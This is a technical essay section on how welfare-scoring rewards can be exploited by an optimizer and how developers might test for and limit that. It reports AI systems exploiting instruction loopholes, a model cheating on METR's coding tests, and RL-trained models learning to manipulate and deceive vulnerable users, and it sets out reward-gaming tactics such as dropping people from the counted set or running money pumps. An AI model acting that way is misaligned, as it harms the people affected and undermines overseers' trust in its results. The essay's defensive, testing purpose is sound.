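Long plans go out of date, so the optimizer must be able to revise them. A developer can allow revisions but score each revised plan from the original starting point, counting what has already happened and any lotteries already held. A second coin toss then earns no extra reward, because the patients have already had equal chances. The developer must keep a record of past lotteries that the optimizer can't delete, since erasing the first toss would let it earn a reward for holding another.

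## What tests of AI systems show

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy against a reward whose judgements reverse depending on who benefits, and then checks whether people end up worse off. The evidence that a trained system would find the exploits described so far is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on ambiguous instructions, coding tests, user feedback and simulated allocation.

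### Loopholes in instructions and tests

An instruction such as "score the people affected" can be read as including or excluding the bystander at 15. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested how models respond to such ambiguity. A prompt told the model to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly. It gave away no more when it had 10,000 objects than when it had 10.

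The rules of a card game had the form "A and B or C", which gives different results depending on which two conditions the reader groups together. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read it the same way would average 50 out of 100. Larger models tended to score above 50, which means they switched readings to suit their goal, but even the best (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) fell far short of 100.

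The behaviour varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave away more than one object. Choi and colleagues supplied the conflicting goal in the prompt and didn't train the models on any reward. Their experiment shows that some models can find a loophole and use it knowing what the user meant, but it doesn't show that training would teach them to.

A more recent case comes from coding. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 tasks and estimated its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR normally counts a trial as a failure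 if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. R&D World gives the estimates under that rule and two others.

| Treatment of cheating trials | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. A test of welfare rewards would face the same problem if the tester waited until after the run to decide whether leaving someone off a list counted as cheating. The test would also need an assessor who could publish freely. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post.

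### Singling out users who can be manipulated

The closest experiment to a direct test is in Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

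Training itself produced the behaviour in Williams and Carroll's models, which treated people differently according to what each could add to the reward. An optimizer that learned to drop low scorers from the counted set would be doing something similar. Williams and Carroll's models had to influence the people who gave feedback, but a person missing from the counted set gives none, so an optimizer could neglect that person without persuading them of anything.

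Targeting also makes harm hard to see in averages. If 98 of 100 users stay at a welfare of 7 and the other two fall from 7 to 2, the average drops only to 6.9. Spot checks can also miss the harm. If 2% of a large population is vulnerable, a random sample of 50 people has about a 36% chance of including none of them. An assessor therefore needs results for each person, or a sample that deliberately includes the people whose harm would most increase the optimizer's reward.

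### Models that allocate welfare

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models distribute something of value. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 recipients of unequal ability. The recipients were smaller language models, and each one's "welfare" was the number of tasks it received. The combined score was

(1 − Gini coefficient) × (tasks solved / cost)

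The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has an equal share. Shi and colleagues call the first factor fairness and the second efficiency.

They conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, but their baselines suggest that this description is too generous. A simple rule that always picked from the most productive recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 70. Random assignment distributed tasks more equally than any model did, and it had a higher combined score than 15 of the 20 models.

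Shi and colleagues then added persuasive text to the prompts of the five models with the highest combined scores and the five with the lowest.

| Text added to the prompt | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a reward for equality | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Threat of a penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Appeal to evidence and social norms | +0.03 | −2.69 |
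| Appeal to fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

Without any persuasion, fairness ranged from 0.415 to 0.637 across the 20 models. The effects of persuasion varied widely. Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, while the promise of a reward lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's by 0.09. Wording unrelated to fairness also affected the results. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

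A model that shifts towards equality when its prompt promises a reward for equality may just be following instructions. The result becomes a concern if a similar model is the judge and the optimizer writes the text it reads. The optimizer could then change how much weight the judge gives inequality without adding a bystander or regrouping anyone. The benchmark tested models as allocators, so it doesn't show how much such text would shift a judge's verdicts.

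The benchmark's score could also produce reversals. If efficiency were total welfare, the score would equal one of the egalitarian formulas that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, with α = ½. The distribution (5, 5) would then beat (4, 7) by 10 to 9.5, but adding a bystander with a welfare of 15 would put (4, 7) ahead by 18.7 to 18.3. Researchers could come close to the missing experiment by training an allocator on such a score and including some recipients whose share it can't change.

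### How much a loop can earn

An optimizer is more likely to learn a money pump if the pump pays well. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, devised an index of how much a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. Suppose the shopper buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, and each time the other basket would have cost less. The index is

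[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. For example, coffee costs $2 and tea $1 in one week, and the prices swap the next week. A shopper buys three coffees and one tea in the first week, then one coffee and three teas in the second, paying $7 each time. The other basket would have cost $5 in both weeks. A trader who bought each basket when it cost $5 and sold it to the shopper for $7 would make $4, so the index is 4/14, or 29%. For longer loops, the formula adds up the gap at every step.

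Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households. The purchases of 396 households were inconsistent at some point, but the index was typically only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Echenique and colleagues couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the inconsistencies. They acknowledge that their test tends to reject consistency too rarely, so this result is weak evidence that the shoppers were consistent.

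A developer could compute an index for a reward model by dividing the net reward around a loop by the combined size of its gains and losses. In the earlier pump, where the scoring program counted only the people each step affected, both steps earned 2 points, so the index is 4/4 = 1. When the program counts everyone, the steps earn −2 and +2, so the index is 0/4 = 0. The index doesn't measure how much the third person loses, so the developer must record that harm separately.

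With 26 observations per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that the average and median index over all loops are computationally hard to calculate, while the maximum and minimum are not. The maximum is also more useful here, because an optimizer has an incentive to look for the loop with the largest gain.

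The index is less suitable as a training penalty. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that it is positive exactly when the choices are inconsistent, but can jump when a choice changes slightly. In the coffee example, if the first week's gap fell just below zero, the choices would become consistent and the index would drop straight to zero, even if the second week's gap were still $2.

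### The sure loss in a model's answers

A related measure applies to probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's stated probabilities as prices for bets and compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever happens:

sure loss = max over bets of [min over outcomes of the bettor's payoff]

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two events that couldn't both happen, but 0.8167 to one of them happening, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. With total stakes limited to 1, a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 by staking a third of a unit on each of the three bets.

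Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time when each question was repeated five times, so random variation explains little of its loss. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as having had coffee that morning, could raise the loss, sometimes tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the loss.

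*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities depend on the event or on the words used to describe it. If the model gives two descriptions of the same event different probabilities, a bettor can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, so the model is sure to lose. The paper records only whether a sure loss exists, because a bettor can make the loss as large as they like by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the stakes, so the sizes of losses can be compared.

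Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured this loss in four small models by asking the same questions in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The planned test for inconsistencies within each format found a negligible median loss. A later, unplanned comparison between formats found average losses of 0.02 to 0.15, which correspond to probabilities about 4 to 30 percentage points apart because the bettor splits the stake between two bets. The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and switching languages is a bigger change than rephrasing a sentence.

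Dragonevskiy also trained models with a penalty for the sure loss. In the first attempt, half of the runs removed inconsistency but made the models less accurate, for example by giving every claim a probability near 50%. Adding a term that rewarded accurate probabilities mostly solved this.

The measure also applies directly to pairwise preference models, because they output probabilities. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance of beating B when A is shown first, and B a 55% chance of beating A when B is shown first. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so the extra 15 points allow a sure profit of 0.075 per unit staked.

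However, a model can pass both kinds of test and still reverse, as the running score does when it covers everyone. Andrews similarly points out that a model can satisfy every consistency axiom while pursuing a terrible objective.

### A test for bystander exploits

A developer could test for these exploits in stages, beginning with the reward model alone. Before starting, the developer would write down who counts, what makes one outcome worse than another, and which actions count as cheating.

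In the first stage, the reward model scores the options (5, 5) and (4, 9) alone, then with the same bystander added to both at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. A model that had learned the running score would switch its preferred option once, between 6 and 9. Since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks can change answers, the developer should also add a sentence of similar length about something else, such as the colour of the clinic's walls. If that causes as many switches as the bystander does, the model is probably reacting to extra text.

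Next, the developer describes the same people under different headings, in different words and in a different order. Any change in the score is description dependence. To test whether the agenda affects the outcome, the developer presents one set of proposals in several orders, accepts each proposal that raises the score, and compares the final outcomes.

A developer can automate the search for loops by listing a few hundred outcomes and recording the reward for moving from each one to every other. A standard shortest-path algorithm can then detect whether any loop has a positive total reward. A search limited to loops that return to exactly the same outcome would miss the earlier pump, so the developer also adds a zero-reward link from each outcome to any outcome that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The pump then appears as a loop that earns 4 points.

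These stages show which exploits exist, but not whether an optimizer would learn to use them. To test this, the developer trains one optimizer that can influence a single thing at a time, such as the list of people, the headings or the order of proposals. A second optimizer trains on the same reward with all of these fixed, and a third trains on a separable reward. Assessors who don't know the rewards then judge the outcomes from complete records for each person, using the standard chosen at the start.

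| Result | Change in reward | Independent assessment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a bystander at 15 to both options switches the ranking of (5, 5) and (4, 9) | None earned | No outcome has changed | Reversal only |
| New headings raise the lowest group average | 3 to 5 | Nobody's welfare has changed | Description dependence |
| The person at 1 leaves the counted set and falls to 0 | 7 to 10 | One person loses and nobody gains | Exploit |
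| The optimizer goes round the pump five times | +20 | The third person loses 5 and nobody gains | Exploit |
| The optimizer brings in a person at 15, then moves the first two to (4, 9) | 10 to 17 | Total welfare rises, but the first two people's own score falls from 10 to 8 | Depends on the standard chosen beforehand |

The last case is the one that testers are most likely to argue about afterwards.

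If an optimizer finds no exploits, it may have been too weak or trained too briefly. To check, the developer can plant an easy exploit, such as a button that removes the worst-off person from the list, and see whether the optimizer finds it during training. If it doesn't, its failure to find subtler exploits is only weak evidence that a stronger optimizer would miss them too.

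## What a separable target costs and what it leaves open

A developer who can't control the list of bystanders can make them irrelevant by using a separable target. The developer trains a single function f, applies it to each person's welfare and adds the results, so anyone who fares the same under both options cancels out.

Machine learning already uses similar sums. Rosenfeld and Xu propose one as a general objective in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2026). Their objective averages people's utilities after multiplying each by a weight that a planner chooses. They point out that ordinary accuracy is the special case where a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone and all weights are equal.

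### When ignoring bystanders amounts to a sum

A ranking can ignore bystanders without being a sum, as leximin does. Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, proved in 1960 that this can't happen under certain further conditions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a more general version. Applied to the welfare of a fixed group of people, its conditions are:

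- Each person's welfare can take any value in an interval, and every combination of levels is possible.
- The ranking covers every pair of distributions and is transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so a strict preference survives small enough changes in welfare.
- If someone has the same welfare in both options, changing that shared level never changes the ranking.
- The welfare of at least three people makes a difference to the ranking.

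Any ranking that meets these conditions can be represented by a sum of continuous functions, one for each person. If the ranking also treats people interchangeably, the same function f can be used for everyone. Leximin fails the continuity condition because it ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6) but ranks (4.999, 100) below (5, 6). According to Wakker, Gorman showed in 1968 that a weaker version of the condition about shared levels is enough.

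A developer who tested only two-person distributions could miss that a score can't be written as a sum of separate terms for each person. Suppose a score is total welfare minus half the gap between the best-off and worst-off. With two people, more welfare for either always raises this score, so it meets the condition that shared levels don't affect the ranking. It ranks (2, 6) equal to (3, 3), at 6, and (3, 9) equal to (4, 6), at 9. In any sum, these two ties would force (2, 9) and (4, 3) to tie as well, but their scores are 7.5 and 6.5. For two people, Wakker therefore adds the Thomsen condition, which requires that the third tie follow from the other two. Adding a bystander at 6 to both sides of the first tie also breaks it, because (2, 6) then beats (3, 3) by 12 to 10.5.

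Coarse data are another obstacle. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that ignoring bystanders guarantees a sum only if at least three components are solvable, which roughly means that each can be adjusted finely enough to make two options exactly equal. Welfare on a five-point scale usually fails this test. A fixed budget, for instance, may also make some combinations of welfare impossible. *From local to global additive representation* (1993) shows that a ranking can then be a sum near every distribution without being a single sum overall. Finding no reversals in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that a sum would fit it.

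Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) report in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that, even when the number of people can vary, a fully separable ranking still takes the form of a sum if it is complete and continuous, treats people interchangeably, and counts a gain to anyone as an improvement when nobody loses. Each person then contributes f(w) minus a constant, which determines how well off a newcomer must be to raise the score.

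Comparisons between distributions of the same number of people can't determine that constant. For example, (4, 9) scores 3 more than (5, 5) whether f(w) = w or f(w) = w + 3, but adding a person at −2 lowers the score by 2 under the first function and raises it by 1 under the second. Developers must either have annotators compare populations of different sizes or choose the constant themselves.

### The loss of fit

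Suppose annotators choose between the same two distributions in two equally common contexts, one with a bystander and one without. A share p choose the more equal option in one context and a share q in the other. A model whose input includes the bystander can predict p and q separately. A separable sum must give the same probability in both contexts, and the best single value is the average, m = (p + q)/2.

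Training usually minimizes log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the choice an annotator made. Using one probability adds

H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2, where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of choices. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

| Shares in the two contexts | Best single probability | Added loss, in nats | Choices predicted correctly with separate probabilities | With one probability |
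|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% and 86% | 82% | 0.005 | 82% | 82% |
| 30% and 70% | 50% | 0.08 | 70% | 50% |
| 12% and 88% | 50% | 0.33 | 88% | 50% |

The figures of 78% and 86% come from Michaelson's scholarship survey. The majority prefers the same option in both contexts, so a sum loses no accuracy. The added loss of 0.005 may partly reflect chance, since two groups of 96 people drawn from the same population would produce an added loss of about 0.003 on average. The shares in the other two rows are invented. In those rows, the majority preference flips between contexts, so a sum can do no better than chance.

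The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap between the shares, so a small shift in opinion raises it only slightly. But an average over a whole dataset can hide a serious failure in a rare context. If 30% choose the equal option in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 70% do in the rest, the best single probability is 34%. The average loss rises by only 0.03 nats, but the loss in the rare context rises by 0.27 nats, and the model now predicts the wrong majority there. A developer should therefore measure the loss separately for each set of bystanders.

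These figures are the least that a sum can lose on one pair of options. The same f also has to fit every other pair, which may push its prediction for this pair away from m.

### Equality and priority

Fitting annotators' choices well is worthwhile only if those choices deserve to be followed. Whether bystanders should matter is part of a dispute between egalitarians and prioritarians. According to Voorhoeve's *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority* (2015), egalitarians believe that unfair inequality is bad in itself because it is unfair. Prioritarians give more weight to the worse-off, but hold that the value of a benefit doesn't depend on how anyone else fares. Larry Temkin and John Broome are prominent egalitarians, and Tarsney and Thomas list Derek Parfit and Matthew Adler among prioritarianism's defenders.

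A prioritarian gives up nothing in principle by adopting a separable target, since prioritarianism is already separable. Many egalitarians would say such a target leaves out what they care about. Broome (2015) argues in *Equality versus Priority* that the two views must sometimes disagree, because there are pairs of alternatives that prioritarians must rank as equal and egalitarians must not.

A coin toss can produce such a pair. Suppose one plan gives two people 9 each on heads and 4 each on tails. A second plan gives one of them 9 and the other 4, with the coin deciding who gets which. Each person has the same chances under both plans. If the developer adds up the square roots of welfare and averages over the toss, both plans score 5. The running score averages 13 for the plan that keeps the two people equal and 8 for the other.

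In *Equality versus Priority*, Fleurbaey (2015) examines Broome's case but questions how much the distinction matters. He argues that one should separate a ranking from people's reasons for it, and that someone can value both equality and separability. Some egalitarians and prioritarians may then share a ranking for different reasons.

A prioritarian and an egalitarian can agree on a separable ranking, such as the sum of square roots. It ranks welfare levels of (4, 9) equal to (6.25, 6.25), although the average of 4 and 9 is 6.5. A prioritarian would attribute the 0.25 difference to welfare counting for less at higher levels, while an egalitarian could call it a penalty for inequality. A separable target therefore conflicts with the views of egalitarians who would also reverse their judgement when a bystander's welfare changes.

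Prioritarians often raise the levelling-down objection against egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, then bringing the better-off down to the level of the worse-off is an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. *In defense of priority and equality* (2015) replies that prioritarians can't use this objection, because their view can also recommend something that is better for no one.

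*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) gives an example of the difficulty. One policy raises either Janet's or John's welfare by 900, with equal chances, and another raises both by 400. If they both start at 0, each expects 450 from the gamble and 400 from the certain policy. But the sum of the square roots of their welfare is 30 whoever wins the gamble, and 40 under the certain policy. A reward based on this sum would favour the certain policy, even though each person's expected welfare is 50 lower than under the gamble.

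Adler and Sanchirico prove that any score that judges final outcomes with a concern for equality conflicts with people's prospects in some such case. They accept the conflict and conclude that policymakers should still judge outcomes. If an optimizer swapped the gamble for the certain policy, whether that was an exploit would depend on whether the developer had chosen expected or actual welfare as the standard.

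Other arguments about bystanders don't depend on the value of equality. Tarsney and colleagues discuss the "Egyptology" objection to average utilitarianism, that the welfare of ancient Egyptians shouldn't affect whether it is good to have a child today. Full separability avoids every objection of this kind. But Tarsney and colleagues add that it is more reasonable to consider people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Someone could therefore reject the influence of distant strangers and still care about inequality between neighbours.

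Germain (2025), in *Consumer welfare beyond GDP*, gives a different reason to count bystanders. This working paper considers people who differ in their tastes, resources and the prices they face, and it proves that no ranking can meet all of these requirements:

- If everyone has the same resources and prices, leaving people to make their own purchases is better than redistributing money.
- If two people have the same tastes, exchanging what they consume makes no difference.
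- People who consume the same under both options don't affect the ranking, whatever their tastes, resources or prices.

Germain weakens the last requirement because bystanders have resources that affect how much redistribution is possible. Under his weaker version, one can ignore bystanders only when total resources do not grow between the economies compared. A reward model that is given only each person's final welfare would have no information about those resources, so adding a pattern term to it wouldn't address this concern.

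### How much inequality aversion a sum can keep

Forcing the reward to be a sum doesn't limit how strongly it favours the worse-off. Suppose two people start at (5, 5) and one falls to 4. The table gives the welfare the other would need to keep the score the same, for increasingly curved choices of f.

| f(w) | Welfare the other person needs |
|---|---|
| w | 6 |
| √w | 6.11 |
| log w | 6.25 |
| −1/w | 6.67 |
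| −1/w² | 7.56 |
| −1/w³ | 13.9 |
| −1/w⁴ | No amount is enough |

With −1/w³ or −1/w⁴, the sum ranks (5, 5) above (4, 9), as the running score does when the two people are alone. But the sum must then keep that ranking whatever bystander is added. Under the running score, no amount of welfare for the second person makes up for the first person's drop from 5 to 4 when they are alone, but 7 is enough when there is a bystander at 15. If a developer chose −1/w², 7.56 would be enough with or without a bystander, which is close to the running score with that bystander and far from it without one.

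With a curved f, the penalty for inequality also depends on absolute levels. Under −1/w³, a rise from 105 to 106.04 offsets a fall from 105 to 104, so the sum barely penalizes inequality among people who are well off. The running score penalizes the same gap equally at every level. Developers who care about hardship may prefer the sum, but those who care about unequal status would lose a penalty they wanted to preserve.

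### What an optimizer can still exploit

If f is zero at some level of welfare, adding anyone above that level raises the score, and so does removing anyone below it. If f(w) = w, ten people at welfare 10 score 100, and 1,001 people at welfare 0.1 score 100.1. Tarsney and Thomas describe this as the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with good lives, a large enough population of people with barely good lives is better.

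They also give an example of how strong the incentive can get. Ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and one can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Under total welfare, creating people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, and its advantage then grows without limit. Under average welfare, raising the existing people to 2 is better however many people could be created. An optimizer that can easily create beneficiaries would therefore gain more under a sum than under an average.

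Raising the zero point to 2 means that creating people at 0.1 lowers the reward, but it causes other problems. The reward then rises when a person at 1 leaves the counted set, and the optimizer can let that person fall to −5 without lowering the reward. Adding 100 people at 1 also reduces the reward by 100 points, while adding 10 people at −7 reduces it by only 90, so between the two the optimizer would create the people whose lives are worse than nothing.

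Some of the functions most averse to inequality, such as −1/w, are negative at every positive level of welfare. They have no zero point, so their sum rises whenever anyone leaves. Using 0.5 − 1/w creates a zero point at a welfare of 2 without changing any comparison between distributions among the same people. A developer who fitted f only to such comparisons could therefore release a reward model that gives a higher score for losing every user, and the validation data would not reveal the problem. A fixed list removes this reward, as it does for other scores.

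A sum also lets many tiny gains outweigh one grave loss. Suppose one person falls from 5 to 1 while everyone else rises from 9 to 9.01. Under total welfare, the score rises if more than 400 others gain. Under the sum of square roots it takes 742, and under −1/w³ about 217,000. A service with millions of users can easily exceed these numbers. The running score has the same weakness, with a threshold of about 800.

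Total welfare rises in the first case, so a tester whose standard was total welfare would not call it an exploit, but one who had ruled out taking anyone below 2 would. A developer can enforce that limit separately by rejecting every option that takes someone below 2, whatever its score. This rule applies to each person separately, so changing the bystanders doesn't change which options it rejects. But it still allows the optimizer to take any number of people down to just above 2.

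An optimizer can still gain by reporting welfare falsely. Under the sum of square roots, overstating a person's welfare as 2 when it is 1 adds 0.41 to the score, while overstating it as 10 when it is 9 adds 0.16. The optimizer therefore gains most by overstating the welfare of the people who most need help.

People may also understate their own welfare to attract help. If a person at 4 claims to be at 1, a unit of help appears to add 0.41 to the score when it really adds 0.24. That puts them ahead of someone who is truly at 2, for whom it adds 0.32. Rosenfeld and Xu note that planners may need incentives for truthful reporting, and that competition for a limited school programme can favour students who are better able to appear qualified. A separable reward provides no such incentive, so developers still need independent checks on people's welfare.

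### Adding a bounded term for the pattern

A compromise between a sum and a score of the whole distribution can be worse than either. Tarsney and colleagues examine one that averages the welfare of people born in each period and then adds the averages. In their example, two people born in the first period have welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one born in the second has 11, so the score is 26 + 11 = 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit, the averages become 30 and 15. The score rises to 45, although all three people are worse off.

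A safer compromise limits how much the pattern can contribute. Let the reward be

R = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ) + λP

where P measures the pattern of welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. For an illustration, let f(w) = w, let P be the worst-off person's welfare divided by the best-off person's, and let λ be 6.

| Distribution | Total | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
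| (5, 5) | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| (4, 9) | 13 | 0.44 | 15.7 |
| (5, 5, 15) | 25 | 0.33 | 27 |
| (4, 9, 15) | 28 | 0.27 | 29.6 |

This reward keeps the reversal from the running example. It can score the option with the lower sum higher only when the two sums differ by less than λ, so no bystander could make an option score higher if its sum was 7 lower.

The same limit applies to a whole series of changes. With a fixed counted set, the intermediate rewards cancel, so the net change in R equals the change in the sum of welfare plus λ times the change in P. Since P can rise by at most 1, if R has gone up, the sum cannot have fallen by λ or more, however many steps the optimizer took. For example, moving from (0, 12) to (3.1, 3.1) raises R from 12 to 12.2 while the sum falls from 12 to 6.2. That fall of 5.8 is close to the largest possible under this reward when R rises.

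The limit still allows the reward to rise when someone loses and nobody gains. Cutting the better-off person in (4, 4.5) to 4, for example, raises it from 13.8 to 14. The levelling-down objection therefore describes a real but small exploit here. The developer can prevent it by choosing a P that never rises when someone loses, such as the lowest welfare divided by 10 and capped at 1. But λ would then have to exceed 30 for (5, 5) to beat (4, 9), so the reward could rise despite much larger falls in total welfare. This P would also keep (5, 5) ahead when the bystander is at 15, which removes the reversal that the term was meant to preserve.

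Setting λ is harder for large groups. A weight of 6 would almost never affect a choice among plans for 1,000 people. If the developer kept the weight at 3 per person, λ would be 3,000, and an improvement in the pattern could outweigh a loss of 10 units for each of 299 people. The limit also applies to the sum of f, which may differ greatly from total welfare. Under the square root, when a person's welfare falls from 10,000 to 9,801, total welfare falls by 199 units but the sum of f falls by only 1.

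The limit fails if the counted set changes between steps. Suppose a program uses this reward with λ = 6 but counts only the people each step affects. Moving from (4, 9, 15) to (5, 5, 15) then earns 0.3 points, and moving on to (4, 9, 14) earns another 1.7. Seven such rounds earn about 13.8 points and lower the third person's welfare from 15 to 8. Total welfare has fallen by 7, which is more than λ, and the optimizer could continue. If the program had counted all three people throughout, the reward would have dropped by 5.9.

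### The three designs compared

The comparison below assumes that every design scores individuals rather than group averages and that f always rises with welfare. The intermediate design uses λ = 6 and the ratio of worst-off to best-off.

| What the optimizer does | Total minus gap | Separable sum | Sum plus λP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a bystander to reverse a choice | Can work | Can't work | Works only if the sums differ by less than λ |
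| Drops the person at 1 from (1, 5, 5) | Gains 3 | Gains only if f is negative at 1 | Gains 3.8 |
| Creates a new person | Gains if the newcomer has more than half the lowest welfare | Gains if f is positive at the newcomer's welfare | Like the sum, but a fall in P can cost up to λ |
| Redraws the groups | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Goes round in a circle, with everyone counted | Earns nothing | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
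| Repeats the pump, with only affected people counted | Earns 4 in the first round | Loses | Earns about 2 in the first round |
| Reorders proposals that affect different people | Can change the result | Can't change the result | Can change the result in close cases |
| Harms someone and helps nobody, with a fixed list | Never gains, but may lose nothing | Always loses | Can gain while the sum falls by less than λ |
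| Takes a lot from one person to give a little to many | Can gain | Can gain | Can gain |
| Reports false levels of welfare | Can gain | Can gain | Can gain |

The sum is the better choice when the developer can identify everyone a decision affects but not all the bystanders, since neither of the other designs is safe without a fixed list of bystanders. It is also better when the majority of annotators gives the same answer whoever the bystanders are, because the reward then loses little accuracy. If the majority reverses when the bystanders change, and annotators still endorse the change after seeing both answers, the intermediate design can preserve some of these reversals. The developer should then set λ by deciding how large a fall in the sum is acceptable, and check how many reversals remain. Setting λ by how well the model fits the annotators would not limit how much harm is possible.
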